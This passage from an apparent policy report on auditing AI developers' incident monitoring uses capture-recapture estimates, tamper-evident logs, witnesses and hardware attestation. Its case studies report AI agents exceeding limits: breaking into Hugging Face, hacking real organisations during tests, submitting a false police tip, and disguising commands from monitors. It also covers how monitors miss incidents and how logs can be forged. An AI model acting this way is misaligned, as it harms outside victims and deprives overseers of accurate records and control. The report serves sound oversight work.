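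The 60% measures recall only if all 20 outside incidents occurred in monitored activity and the company lists everything it flags. Otherwise it combines coverage, recall and escalation. The combined figure can still distinguish the two developers from the earlier example, which each reported 12 incidents. Suppose outsiders find a quarter of each company's incidents. They would find 10 of the first developer's incidents, about three of which would be on its list, giving an estimated total of 12 × 10 ÷ 3 = 40. They would find three of the second developer's, all on its list, giving an estimated total of 12 × 3 ÷ 3 = 12. Real estimates from numbers this small could easily be far off, but they would use evidence that the company's count doesn't contain.

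### Why the total is usually too low

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But an attack that takes down a website is likely to be on both lists, and a subtle attack is likely to be on neither.

Suppose there were 100 incidents, 25 conspicuous and 75 quiet. The company lists 20 conspicuous incidents and 10 quiet ones, while outsiders list 15 conspicuous and 5 quiet. About 12 conspicuous incidents would be on both lists (20 × 15 ÷ 25), and probably no more than one quiet one. If no quiet incidents are on both lists, the formula gives a total of 50 (30 × 20 ÷ 12), half the true number. Calculating each group separately gives the right answer for the conspicuous incidents but requires dividing by zero for the quiet ones.

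The estimated total will also be too low if a company adds an incident to its list after hearing from the victim, or if outsiders learn of one from the company's announcement, because this copying increases the overlap. Each incident should go only on the lists of those who found it independently. If the company and outsiders tend to notice different kinds of incident, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too high.

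The company and the outsiders must also define incidents the same way. Suppose six of the outsiders' 20 incidents were failed attempts, which the company does not count. Removing them leaves 14, so estimated recall rises to 86% and the estimated total falls to 35, even though the monitoring has not changed. The regulator should set the definition, and decide what counts as a single incident, before anyone compiles a list. The legal definitions for mandatory reports are too narrow for this purpose.

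### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the July attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind it. An outside list can therefore include a serious incident before anyone has connected it to a developer.

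OpenAI's technical report describes how the companies made the connection. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert about agents inside OpenAI's systems started an investigation, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

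OpenAI had noticed related behaviour well before then:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the research network, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
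| 5 July | After a software server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline and blocked the known flaws; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The attack involved a missed detection, because OpenAI's security tools did not catch the break-in, and a coverage gap, because the monitors that read agents' written reasoning were not running on these tests. The earlier signs look more like alarms that staff received but did not adequately act on. Staff traced the June alert to the right test and let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. A regulator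 who knew only the dates of the attack and the disclosure would not have known about those warnings.

An outside incident can also serve as a test case for a monitor. OpenAI ran the review system from its coding product on records of the attack. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The result is encouraging but covers only one known attack. It also shows that a developer can have a useful monitor without running it where the risk is greatest.

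California's lawsuit shows why a regulator needs a company's list of incidents, not just the total. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and third parties have identified similar attacks since July, including some on foreign government databases of health information. The state says it has the company's total of more than 80 losses of control but not the full details, so officials can't determine how many of the attacks found by third parties are included in that total.

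OpenAI says it has notified affected organisations and created a framework for identifying and disclosing further cases, according to its reply quoted from CNBC in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Its spokesperson also told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. Regulators could partly meet that objection by running the same comparison on every developer. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15 states. These states could start a list of incidents discovered outside the companies by pooling the complaints they receive.

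### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

A victim can report an attack but cannot know how many other agents behaved properly, whereas government testers can work this out from their records of every run. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5 (21%) and in one that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

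That percentage should not be applied to ordinary use. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. The runs also were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's own security staff didn't notice it until 28 July, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no system monitoring the test as it ran, and an agent that avoided Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI published its findings on 4 August, the same day as another outside tester, according to Axios' *Safety testers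 find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

A regulator could use this case to check Anthropic and OpenAI by asking whether either company's monitoring had flagged the runs before AISI told them. But if a developer had agreed not to monitor a trusted tester, its failure to flag the runs would reveal little about how well it monitors customers or its own staff.

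Testers also can't find incidents in models they aren't allowed to test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after the incident and later withheld a new model from the UK's pre-release tests. Such decisions may have good security reasons, but if outside testers then report fewer incidents, a regulator should first check whether they did less testing.

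### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police marked the tip as spam. Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

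The police already had a record of the incident but no reason to think an AI company was involved. The incident therefore belongs on the company's list, not the outsiders', even though an outsider received the tip. The 81 days also combine two delays. Any time before Anthropic discovered the tip indicates a coverage gap or a missed detection, while any time between discovery and the call to the police would make it a late report. Only the company's records can show how long each delay lasted, so a regulator should always ask for the dates of both the discovery and the report.

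Cases like this can help estimate how much outsiders miss. In the worked example, outsiders found 12 of the company's 30 incidents, or 40%. The real figure may be lower. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its break-ins had noticed them, although PBS reports that Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Hugging Face did notice within days, but it is a technology company and used its own AI to analyse the attack. A police department or a small business is less likely to recognise what happened.

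### What an investigator needs afterwards

Comparing a company's records with incidents discovered outside can show that monitoring failed, but finding out why takes an investigation inside the company. Some of the evidence may not last long. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. The responders also wiped and rebuilt compromised machines. Stopping the attack had to come first, but an investigator needs copies of the evidence from before the clean-up. OpenAI did preserve some of this material, and a regulator could require such copies wherever taking them would not prolong an attack.

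The copies also have to be complete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a visit to OpenAI that was meant to last two days. After METR questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data, OpenAI invited the METR team back twice and supplied a fuller set. The team eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, though a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing.

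Investigators also need the exact model versions and a record of their settings and safeguards, so they can repeat the behaviour under different conditions. Under a METR proposal summarised by The Decoder, investigators would also ask whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour. Identifying every affected version can take time. OpenAI reported that the affected family of models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

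OpenAI's records show that responders let the test continue on 27 June, but an investigator would have to ask staff what the responders knew about the message board and whom they consulted. METR's assignment did not cover those questions. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded the company's own investigation process, so METR could explain much more about how the agents behaved than about why people had not stopped them. Anthropic agreed to broader terms for its own break-ins. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

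Finally, investigators need to be free to publish what they find. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, apart from what it noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

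An investigator with legal powers would not need an invitation. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena records and publishes its own findings. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to withhold information. By contrast, whatever OpenAI gives California may strengthen the state's case against it.

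An investigation should also lead to a later test of the repairs. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### Harms that no outsider can see

Incidents discovered outside the company are most useful for exposing coverage gaps and missed detections, because victims can report incidents that the developer never noticed. Comparing these incidents with company records can also provide strong evidence that the developer failed to report one, if its files show that it confirmed the incident months before the victim found out. The comparison reveals dropped alarms only when the incidents behind them later come to light.

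A victim's records can also expose falsification, because the developer and its agents usually cannot edit them. METR found that agents disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. Investigators could use Hugging Face's server logs to help establish what the agents ran there, but not what they ran inside OpenAI.

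The method's main weakness is that it can miss incidents that stay inside a company. When OpenAI's agents took control of an internal server in June, no customer lost data and no website went down. Outsiders would be equally unlikely to notice an agent that sabotaged safety research or switched off a monitor, or a dangerous ability that the developer's tests had missed.

The overlap estimate can hide this. Suppose 10 of the company's 30 incidents left no trace outside. Outsiders could not have listed those 10, so the calculation should use only the other 20, which gives 20 × 20 ÷ 12, or about 33 externally visible incidents. The original total of 50 is right only if the company also catches 60% of the incidents that leave no trace outside, which would mean there are about 17 of them. If it catches only 20%, the two lists would be the same, but there would be 50 such incidents and about 83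 in all.

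## Tamper-evident logs

Comparing a company's files with outside evidence works only if the files still contain what staff and monitors wrote at the time. An employee who backdates a case file, or softens a reviewer's note before an auditor arrives, can make a dropped alarm look like a careful decision. Auditors would struggle to notice such changes by reading the files. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) carefully changed one detail in each of 115 records of AI agents' work. Twenty volunteers then read the altered copies and the originals, with three people judging each one. By majority, they identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. One AI reader identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals, while another identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42%.

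A tamper-evident log lets software check whether records have been changed. Nobody can stop a company from altering files on its own computers, but the log's structure exposes the change to anyone who kept a small piece of evidence from before it.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash.

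*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed keeping a document private by sending a time-stamping service its hash instead. A developer could do the same with a confidential incident file, giving the regulator only the hash. If the developer later handed over a different version of the file, the hashes would not match.

A digital signature shows who issued a message. The company signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the message, the check fails. The signature does not show that the message is true, and the company can later sign a different version.

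### A chain of three entries

Suppose a monitoring log has three entries. The log stores a hash with each one, shown here with invented values cut to four characters:

| | Entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 March, 09:12: monitor raises an alert on session 4071 | 5d20 |
| 2 | 14 March, 15:40: reviewer marks the alert as real and escalates it | b81e |
| 3 | 16 March, 11:05: manager closes the case | 09fa |

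The logging software computes each hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ)

H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of text end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The third hash therefore depends on all three entries.

Someone later changes the second entry to "reviewer marks the alert as harmless". An auditor recomputes the chain from the start. The first hash still comes out as 5d20, but the second comes out as e47c where the log has b81e, so the check fails at entry 2. If the forger had also replaced b81e with e47c, entry 2 would pass but entry 3 would fail, because the software computed the third hash, 09fa, from b81e. If the forger had recomputed and replaced the third hash too, the whole chain would pass.

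A chain can also use a secret key, so that only someone with the key can compute valid hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in short AI logs protected this way. The check caught all 500. But the attacker in these tests did not have the key, and a company that wanted to deceive a regulator would have the key.

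*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes tougher tests for the logs of AI hacking tools, including one in which the attacker rebuilds the entire hash chain. It predicts that a log will pass that test only if an outside party holds an earlier hash.

### Proofs from a Merkle tree

A chain is slow to check. To confirm that one old entry belongs to it, an auditor has to work through every later entry up to a hash they trust. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until one hash remains at the top, called the root. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

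```
                    root
              /              \
          H1-4                H5-8
         /    \              /    \
      H1-2    H3-4        H5-6    H7-8
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     H1  H2  H3  H4      H5  H6  H7  H8
```

H3 is the hash of entry 3, H3-4 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined together, and the root depends on all eight entries. Certificate Transparency uses this structure for its public logs of the certificates that websites present to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines two kinds of proof for these logs.

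An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the root and a copy of entry 3, and wants to know whether that exact entry is in the log. The company supplies three hashes: H4, H1-2 and H5-8. The auditor then:

1. hashes entry 3 to get H3;
2. combines H3 with H4 to get H3-4;
3. combines H1-2 with H3-4 to get H1-4;
4. combines H1-4 with H5-8 to get the root.

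If the result matches the root the auditor already had, entry 3 is in the log, unaltered, and the auditor has confirmed this without seeing the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up. Eight entries need 3 hashes and a billion need 30.

A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one without changing it. Suppose the auditor recorded the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The old root was the hash of H1-4 and H5-6. The company supplies H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two, then combines H5-6 with H7-8 to get H5-8, and H1-4 with H5-8 to get the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries are the same and in the same order in both versions. If someone had altered entry 2 in between, H1-4 would have changed, and no set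 of hashes could produce both roots. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach reported in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that, in a log of 80 million events, proving that a random event was present could take 800 megabytes of data with an ordinary hash chain but took 3 kilobytes with their tree. Their 2009 prototype added 1,750 events a second using one processor core. At that speed, adding an entry for each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would take about three days. The computation required is therefore a weak reason for a developer not to keep such a log.

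### Summaries held outside the company

If only the company held the log, it could rewrite every entry, recompute every hash and sign a new root, and an auditor arriving afterwards would find the log consistent. Haber and Stornetta recognised a version of this problem in their own scheme, where a dishonest service could prepare a fake chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

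To remedy this, the company can send out a signed summary at regular intervals, containing the number of entries, the current root and the time. Each summary takes up only a few hundred bytes of the recipient's storage. A company called Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's method since 1995 and has published its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). To alter earlier records undetected, Surety would have to change the printed newspapers in libraries and homes.

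An AI developer could send its summaries to a regulator. Whenever a new one arrived, the regulator's software would request a consistency proof and raise an alarm if the proof failed. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is not tamper-evident unless someone audits it by requesting these proofs.

The interval between summaries determines how long the company has to alter entries without detection. With daily summaries, an employee could rewrite the afternoon's entries before midnight, while hourly summaries would leave an hour at most. A company often learns that an incident is embarrassing only when a victim contacts it days or weeks later, and by then the regulator would already hold the summary.

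Summaries would also strengthen a whistleblower's evidence. Suppose the engineer who saw 300 flags closed in one afternoon kept a copy of one log entry and its inclusion proof. The regulator could use a summary it already held to confirm that the entry was genuine, without asking the company or revealing that anyone had come forward.

### Two versions of the same log

A company could keep two logs, one that records an incident and one that omits it, and show them to different people. Each would pass every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could defeat Certificate Transparency's auditing this way. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that users can't detect the deception unless they learn, from someone other than the log's operator, which summaries of the log other people received.

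Independent witnesses prevent a developer from showing different versions of its log to different parties. A witness receives each summary of the log, checks that it extends the last one the witness signed, and adds its own signature. An honest witness will never sign two conflicting versions. Regulators and auditors accept a summary only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of signatures to require depends on how many witnesses might cheat. If there are n witnesses and a summary needs q signatures, any two groups of q witnesses share at least 2q − n members. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the overlap is at least three, so the company would have to persuade at least three witnesses to sign two conflicting versions of a summary. If only three signatures were required, one corrupt witness could be enough. Requiring all five would be safest, but then a single witness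 with a broken server could hold up every summary.

The witnesses for an AI developer might be the EU's AI Office, a state regulator, an auditor, a university and a rival developer. They would see hashes and a count of entries, so they would learn almost nothing confidential. Witnessing also takes little work. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small dedicated devices that trusted volunteers already run to witness public software logs. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which 8,000 simulated witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds.

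Witnesses check only that entries are added to the log without changing earlier ones. They would sign a summary of a log full of invented entries, so someone still has to read the log.

### Stolen keys

A thief with the company's signing key could issue false summaries in its name. Witnesses limit the damage, because the thief would have to either steal several of their keys too or send the false summary to an honest witness, which would notice the conflict. The witnesses' signatures also show what the log contained and when, which makes it harder for a company to disown an awkward entry by claiming that someone stole its key.

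An intruder might take over the logging machine, as OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's internal servers. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a log designed for this situation. The machine uses a secret key to authenticate each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives at entry 500 finds the key for the next entry but cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys. The intruder therefore cannot forge earlier entries, and a trusted machine that holds the starting key can detect deletions. Later entries are not protected, because the intruder controls what the machine writes.

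This design protects a developer from hackers and from its own AI agents, but it does not protect a regulator from the developer. The developer could secretly keep the starting key, use it to recreate all the others and forge the whole log. The regulator would still need summaries from before the forgery to rule this out.

### Trusted time

A log's timestamps come from the company's clock, which staff can set to any time. Outside summaries provide a check on when entries were added. If Monday's summary covers 5,000 entries and Tuesday's covers 5,400, the company added entry 5,210 between the two, whatever its timestamp. Witnesses can also refuse to sign a summary if its timestamp is far from the time on their own clocks.

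This evidence matters for reporting deadlines, which in California run from the discovery of an incident. If a reviewer confirmed an incident in the log on 3 March, and a witness signed that night's summary, the company could not later claim that it discovered the incident on 20 March.

But the reviewer might have known for a week before writing the note. Haber and Stornetta point out that if time can pass between creating a document and time-stamping it, the stamp shows only that the document existed when it was stamped. They suggest making the time-stamp part of the event itself, as when a telephone exchange links each call to the one before. A monitor could likewise write its alert to the log before any person sees it, so the company would be unable to delay the entry.

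### How Certificate Transparency caught a mistake

Certificate Transparency is a large-scale example of tamper-evident logging. Browsers confirm that a website is genuine by checking a certificate issued by one of many certificate authorities. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates, which prompted the creation of public logs. Many browsers now reject a certificate without proof that at least two logs have received it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

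Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case where this worked, but slowly. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that helps devices find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without permission. Such a certificate could help an attacker impersonate the service. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

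The certificates were in public logs, but outsiders drew attention to them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first. Cloudflare sells a service that monitors these logs for customers, but it had not monitored them properly for itself. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, and its filters let through too many irrelevant results for staff to review, so it had not turned on alerts for all its domains. It also misjudged two reports sent through its bug-reporting programme before it responded to one on a public mailing list.

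Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most software that uses a service like 1.1.1.1 does not, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and still used them.

AI monitoring logs would lack both advantages that make Certificate Transparency effective. They would be confidential, so victims and researchers could not search them for incidents, and a regulator or auditor would have to do all the searching. There is also no equivalent of the browsers that reject unlogged certificates, so an AI agent can operate even if its activity is missing from the log. A developer could build something similar, for instance by having its computing clusters reject any agent session without a receipt from the log.

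### What a monitoring log should record

A log of alerts and decisions would help an auditor find alarms that nobody investigated. To judge the monitoring as a whole, the auditor also needs to know how it was set up at the time:

| Event | What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or customer session | Model version, team or account type, monitors applied, hash of the transcript | Sessions that no monitor examined |
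| Alert | Session, monitor version, score, time | Alerts that nobody opened |
| Review decision | Reviewer's account, decision, reason, time | Hundreds of flags closed in one afternoon |
| Incident | Dates of discovery, escalation and each outside report | Late or missing reports |
| Change of settings | Old and new detection threshold, sampling rate or filter; who approved it and why | A fall in alerts caused by weaker monitoring |
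| Monitoring switched off | Start, end, systems affected, who approved it and why | Coverage gaps |
| Deletion | Records deleted, the rule that allowed it, who carried it out | Evidence destroyed after an incident |

Changes to detection thresholds can be as important as the alerts. Suppose a monitor scores each session from 0 to 100 and flags those above 70, producing 400 flags a week. If staff raise the threshold to 85, the number might fall to 150. A regulator that saw only the flags could think the company's agents were behaving better. If the log records the change, an auditor could ask why staff made it and examine the sessions that scored between 70 and 85.

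Logs need to show when monitoring was off, because an absence of alerts could mean either that there were no incidents or that the monitor wasn't running. Each monitor could write an entry every minute with the number of sessions it has read, so that a three-hour failure would leave 180 entries missing. If Anthropic's software had automatically logged the setting that switched off its contractors' biological-weapons classifiers, an auditor could have found that gap in the first week.

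The log should also show who or what wrote each entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's software records a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of approving it. Under the company's policy, that email had no valid approval. In a monitoring log, the record of a reviewer's decision is similarly more convincing if it comes from a system that neither the reviewer nor the monitored agent can edit.

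### Keeping records and deleting them

Privacy law can require a company to delete personal data, but removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The usual solution is to log only a hash of each transcript and store the transcript itself elsewhere. The company can then delete a transcript, and every check on the log will still pass.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the time and outcome of each decision. It also logs the erasure. A hash alone may not hide a short or predictable text, because someone could hash likely guesses until one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to each text before hashing it and deleting the string along with the text.

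Crosby and Wallach developed a way for a company to delete log entries under an agreed rule, such as "customer records older than 30 days", and prove that it deleted nothing else. The proof doesn't show that the entries were labelled correctly, so if someone has labelled a record of an attack as routine, the company can delete it and still produce a valid proof.

Encryption also lets a company limit what an auditor reads. Schneier and Kelsey compute their chain from the encrypted entries, so an auditor can check the whole log without reading any of it. A trusted party can then release keys to particular entries, which let the auditor read those entries but not change them. For example, an auditor might get keys to the entries that record review decisions, but not to those that contain customers' conversations.

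Even with a tamper-evident log, deleting transcripts destroys evidence. If a company kept customer transcripts for 30 days and a victim came forward after two months, an auditor could learn that a monitor flagged the session and a reviewer dismissed the alert, but not whether the reviewer was right. A sensible rule would require companies to keep flagged transcripts longer than others, and to keep the hashes, times and decisions for several years.

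### Logs for AI agents

Researchers proposed several tamper-evident logs for AI agents in 2026. *Right to History* applies Certificate Transparency's design to the actions an agent takes on a computer. *NovaFabric* seals the record of a whole agent session and adds a time-stamp from a trusted service. *aiAuthZ* keeps its log off the machine that runs the agent, so an agent that took over that machine could not edit past entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* posts summaries to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and lets a company reveal one event without revealing the rest. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* describes receipts that record which policy a system applied and the evidence for its decision, but the design has no witnesses, so it does not address conflicting versions of the log.

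Tamper-evident logs are rare in widely used software. Dai and colleagues examined 16 widely used programs for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program. Three kept a log that the program itself wrote, and the other thirteen kept no comparable record. Dapr, open-source software for running distributed applications, added tamper detection for its workflow histories in June 2026, but users have to turn it on. The survey did not cover frontier developers' private systems, which may be better.

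Legal requirements are also incomplete. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to be able to record events automatically. It applies from 2 December 2027 for most such uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The article covers how high-risk systems operate, so it may not apply to a developer's monitoring of its own agents. International and European logging standards were close to final in September 2026. A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force would require tamper-evident audit records for AI agents, but it has no legal force. Its minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

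Neither the American state laws nor the EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to send a regulator signed summaries of its monitoring log. New York's new office might be able to add this requirement through its rulemaking power. The summaries would cost little and reveal almost nothing. They would be most valuable if developers began sending them before an incident, since a regulator cannot use a summary to detect changes made to the log before the summary was sent.

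### False entries and missing ones

A tamper-evident log can reveal changes made to entries after they were recorded, but not entries that were false from the start or events that nobody logged.

Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can fail to detect records that were false or incomplete when written. They added one to aider, a program that runs coding agents. In 14 runs they made aider leave the AI model's reply out of its record, and in another 14 they made it insert a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed every check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

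Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, another such program, accepts only one action at a time from a model. When a model requested several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, and the resulting records looked complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not try to guarantee that every event reaches the log.

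A tamper-evident log makes deception harder because an employee has to falsify an entry when writing it, before knowing which incidents will attract attention. Colleagues may notice, and the false entry stays in the log, where investigators can compare it with a victim's records. An automatic alert is even harder to falsify, because someone would have to tamper with the monitor in advance.

For the first developer in the earlier example, a tamper-evident log would preserve all 16 flags, so an auditor could find the four dropped alarms even if a manager later wanted to hide them. It would also preserve the dates needed to show that a report was late or missing. The 16 incidents that the monitors examined but did not flag would appear only as ordinary sessions. The eight incidents in unmonitored activity might not appear at all, and to find them an auditor would need a record from outside the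 monitoring system, such as evidence of what the company's computers ran.

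## Checking that logs match the computation that ran

A monitoring log is complete if it has an entry for every model and agent that ran. A regulator cannot establish this by reading the log, because an unrecorded session leaves no visible gap. But every session runs on chips, which are housed in a building, draw electricity and appear on invoices. The regulator can therefore start by identifying the chips, then check whether the log accounts for what ran on them.

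In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies could evade almost any rule that would slow AI development if they did the prohibited work on computing power that nobody effectively monitors. Companies could evade internal risk monitoring in the same way.

### Attestation of the logging software

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each processor. A check works like this:

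1. As the server starts, it hashes each program before running it, and the processor stores the hashes where later programs cannot overwrite them.
2. The regulator's computer sends the server a new random number.
3. The processor signs the hashes together with that number.
4. The regulator's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved programs.

The random number prevents the developer from replaying an old answer. If an engineer had changed the logging program to skip one team's agents, the program's hash would not match the approved one and the check would fail.

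*Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, describes attestation as already commercially available, within limits that the vendors declare. In published benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 chip, the slowdown was below 7% for most language-model queries. Reviewing the software is probably a larger burden, because someone independent has to read each version of the logging program before approving its hash, and a frontier developer may change its software many times a day. Keeping the logging program small and separate from the developer's other software would make these reviews shorter and less frequent.

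The approval has to cover settings as well as code. If an approved program had included the option that switched off the classifiers for Anthropic's contractors, and the hashes had covered only its code, every server would have passed the check while the classifiers were off.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that it works only on particular chips. According to the paper, these don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses. Cloud companies offer attestation mainly to reassure customers about machines the customers don't control. A regulator would instead be relying on it to detect cheating by a developer that may own the machines and can open them. Researchers have found weaknesses in this kind of hardware, some of which require physical access to exploit, so the regulator would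 also want seals, inspections and prompt security updates.

An attestation covers only the machine that sends it. If the regulator knows of 10,000 chips and receives valid attestations from 9,600, it can ask about the other 400, but it cannot query a cluster it doesn't know about.

### Repeating a sample of the logged work

An auditor can test whether log entries are true by rerunning some of the computations. To rerun a single model answer, the auditor needs the model's weights, the full prompt including any hidden instructions, the settings, and the random numbers used to choose the words. After the developer hands over a hash of the log, the auditor picks entries at random, reruns them on a trusted machine and compares the results. Song points out that customers of a closed model cannot do this because they have neither the weights nor the hidden instructions, but an auditor on the developer's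 premises could have both.

Comparing the results is difficult because they can differ even when a company has been honest. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Sable* (2026) explains that results also vary with the low-level software and with how many requests the chip handles together. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and every later word depends on that one, so an auditor who demanded identical text would accuse honest companies.

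*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values from two runs and allows small differences. For every 32 tokens of text, the company running the model records the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, compressed into 258 bytes. Storing all the values would take about 262,000 bytes for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The auditor then runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and checks that the largest values are in the same places and nearly the same size. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the two runs used different types of chip.

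A company can still defeat this comparison through what Song describes as "laundering": it generates the text with a cheap model, then runs the stated model over that text to produce the right internal values. To catch this, the auditor also has to check whether the stated model would have generated that text.

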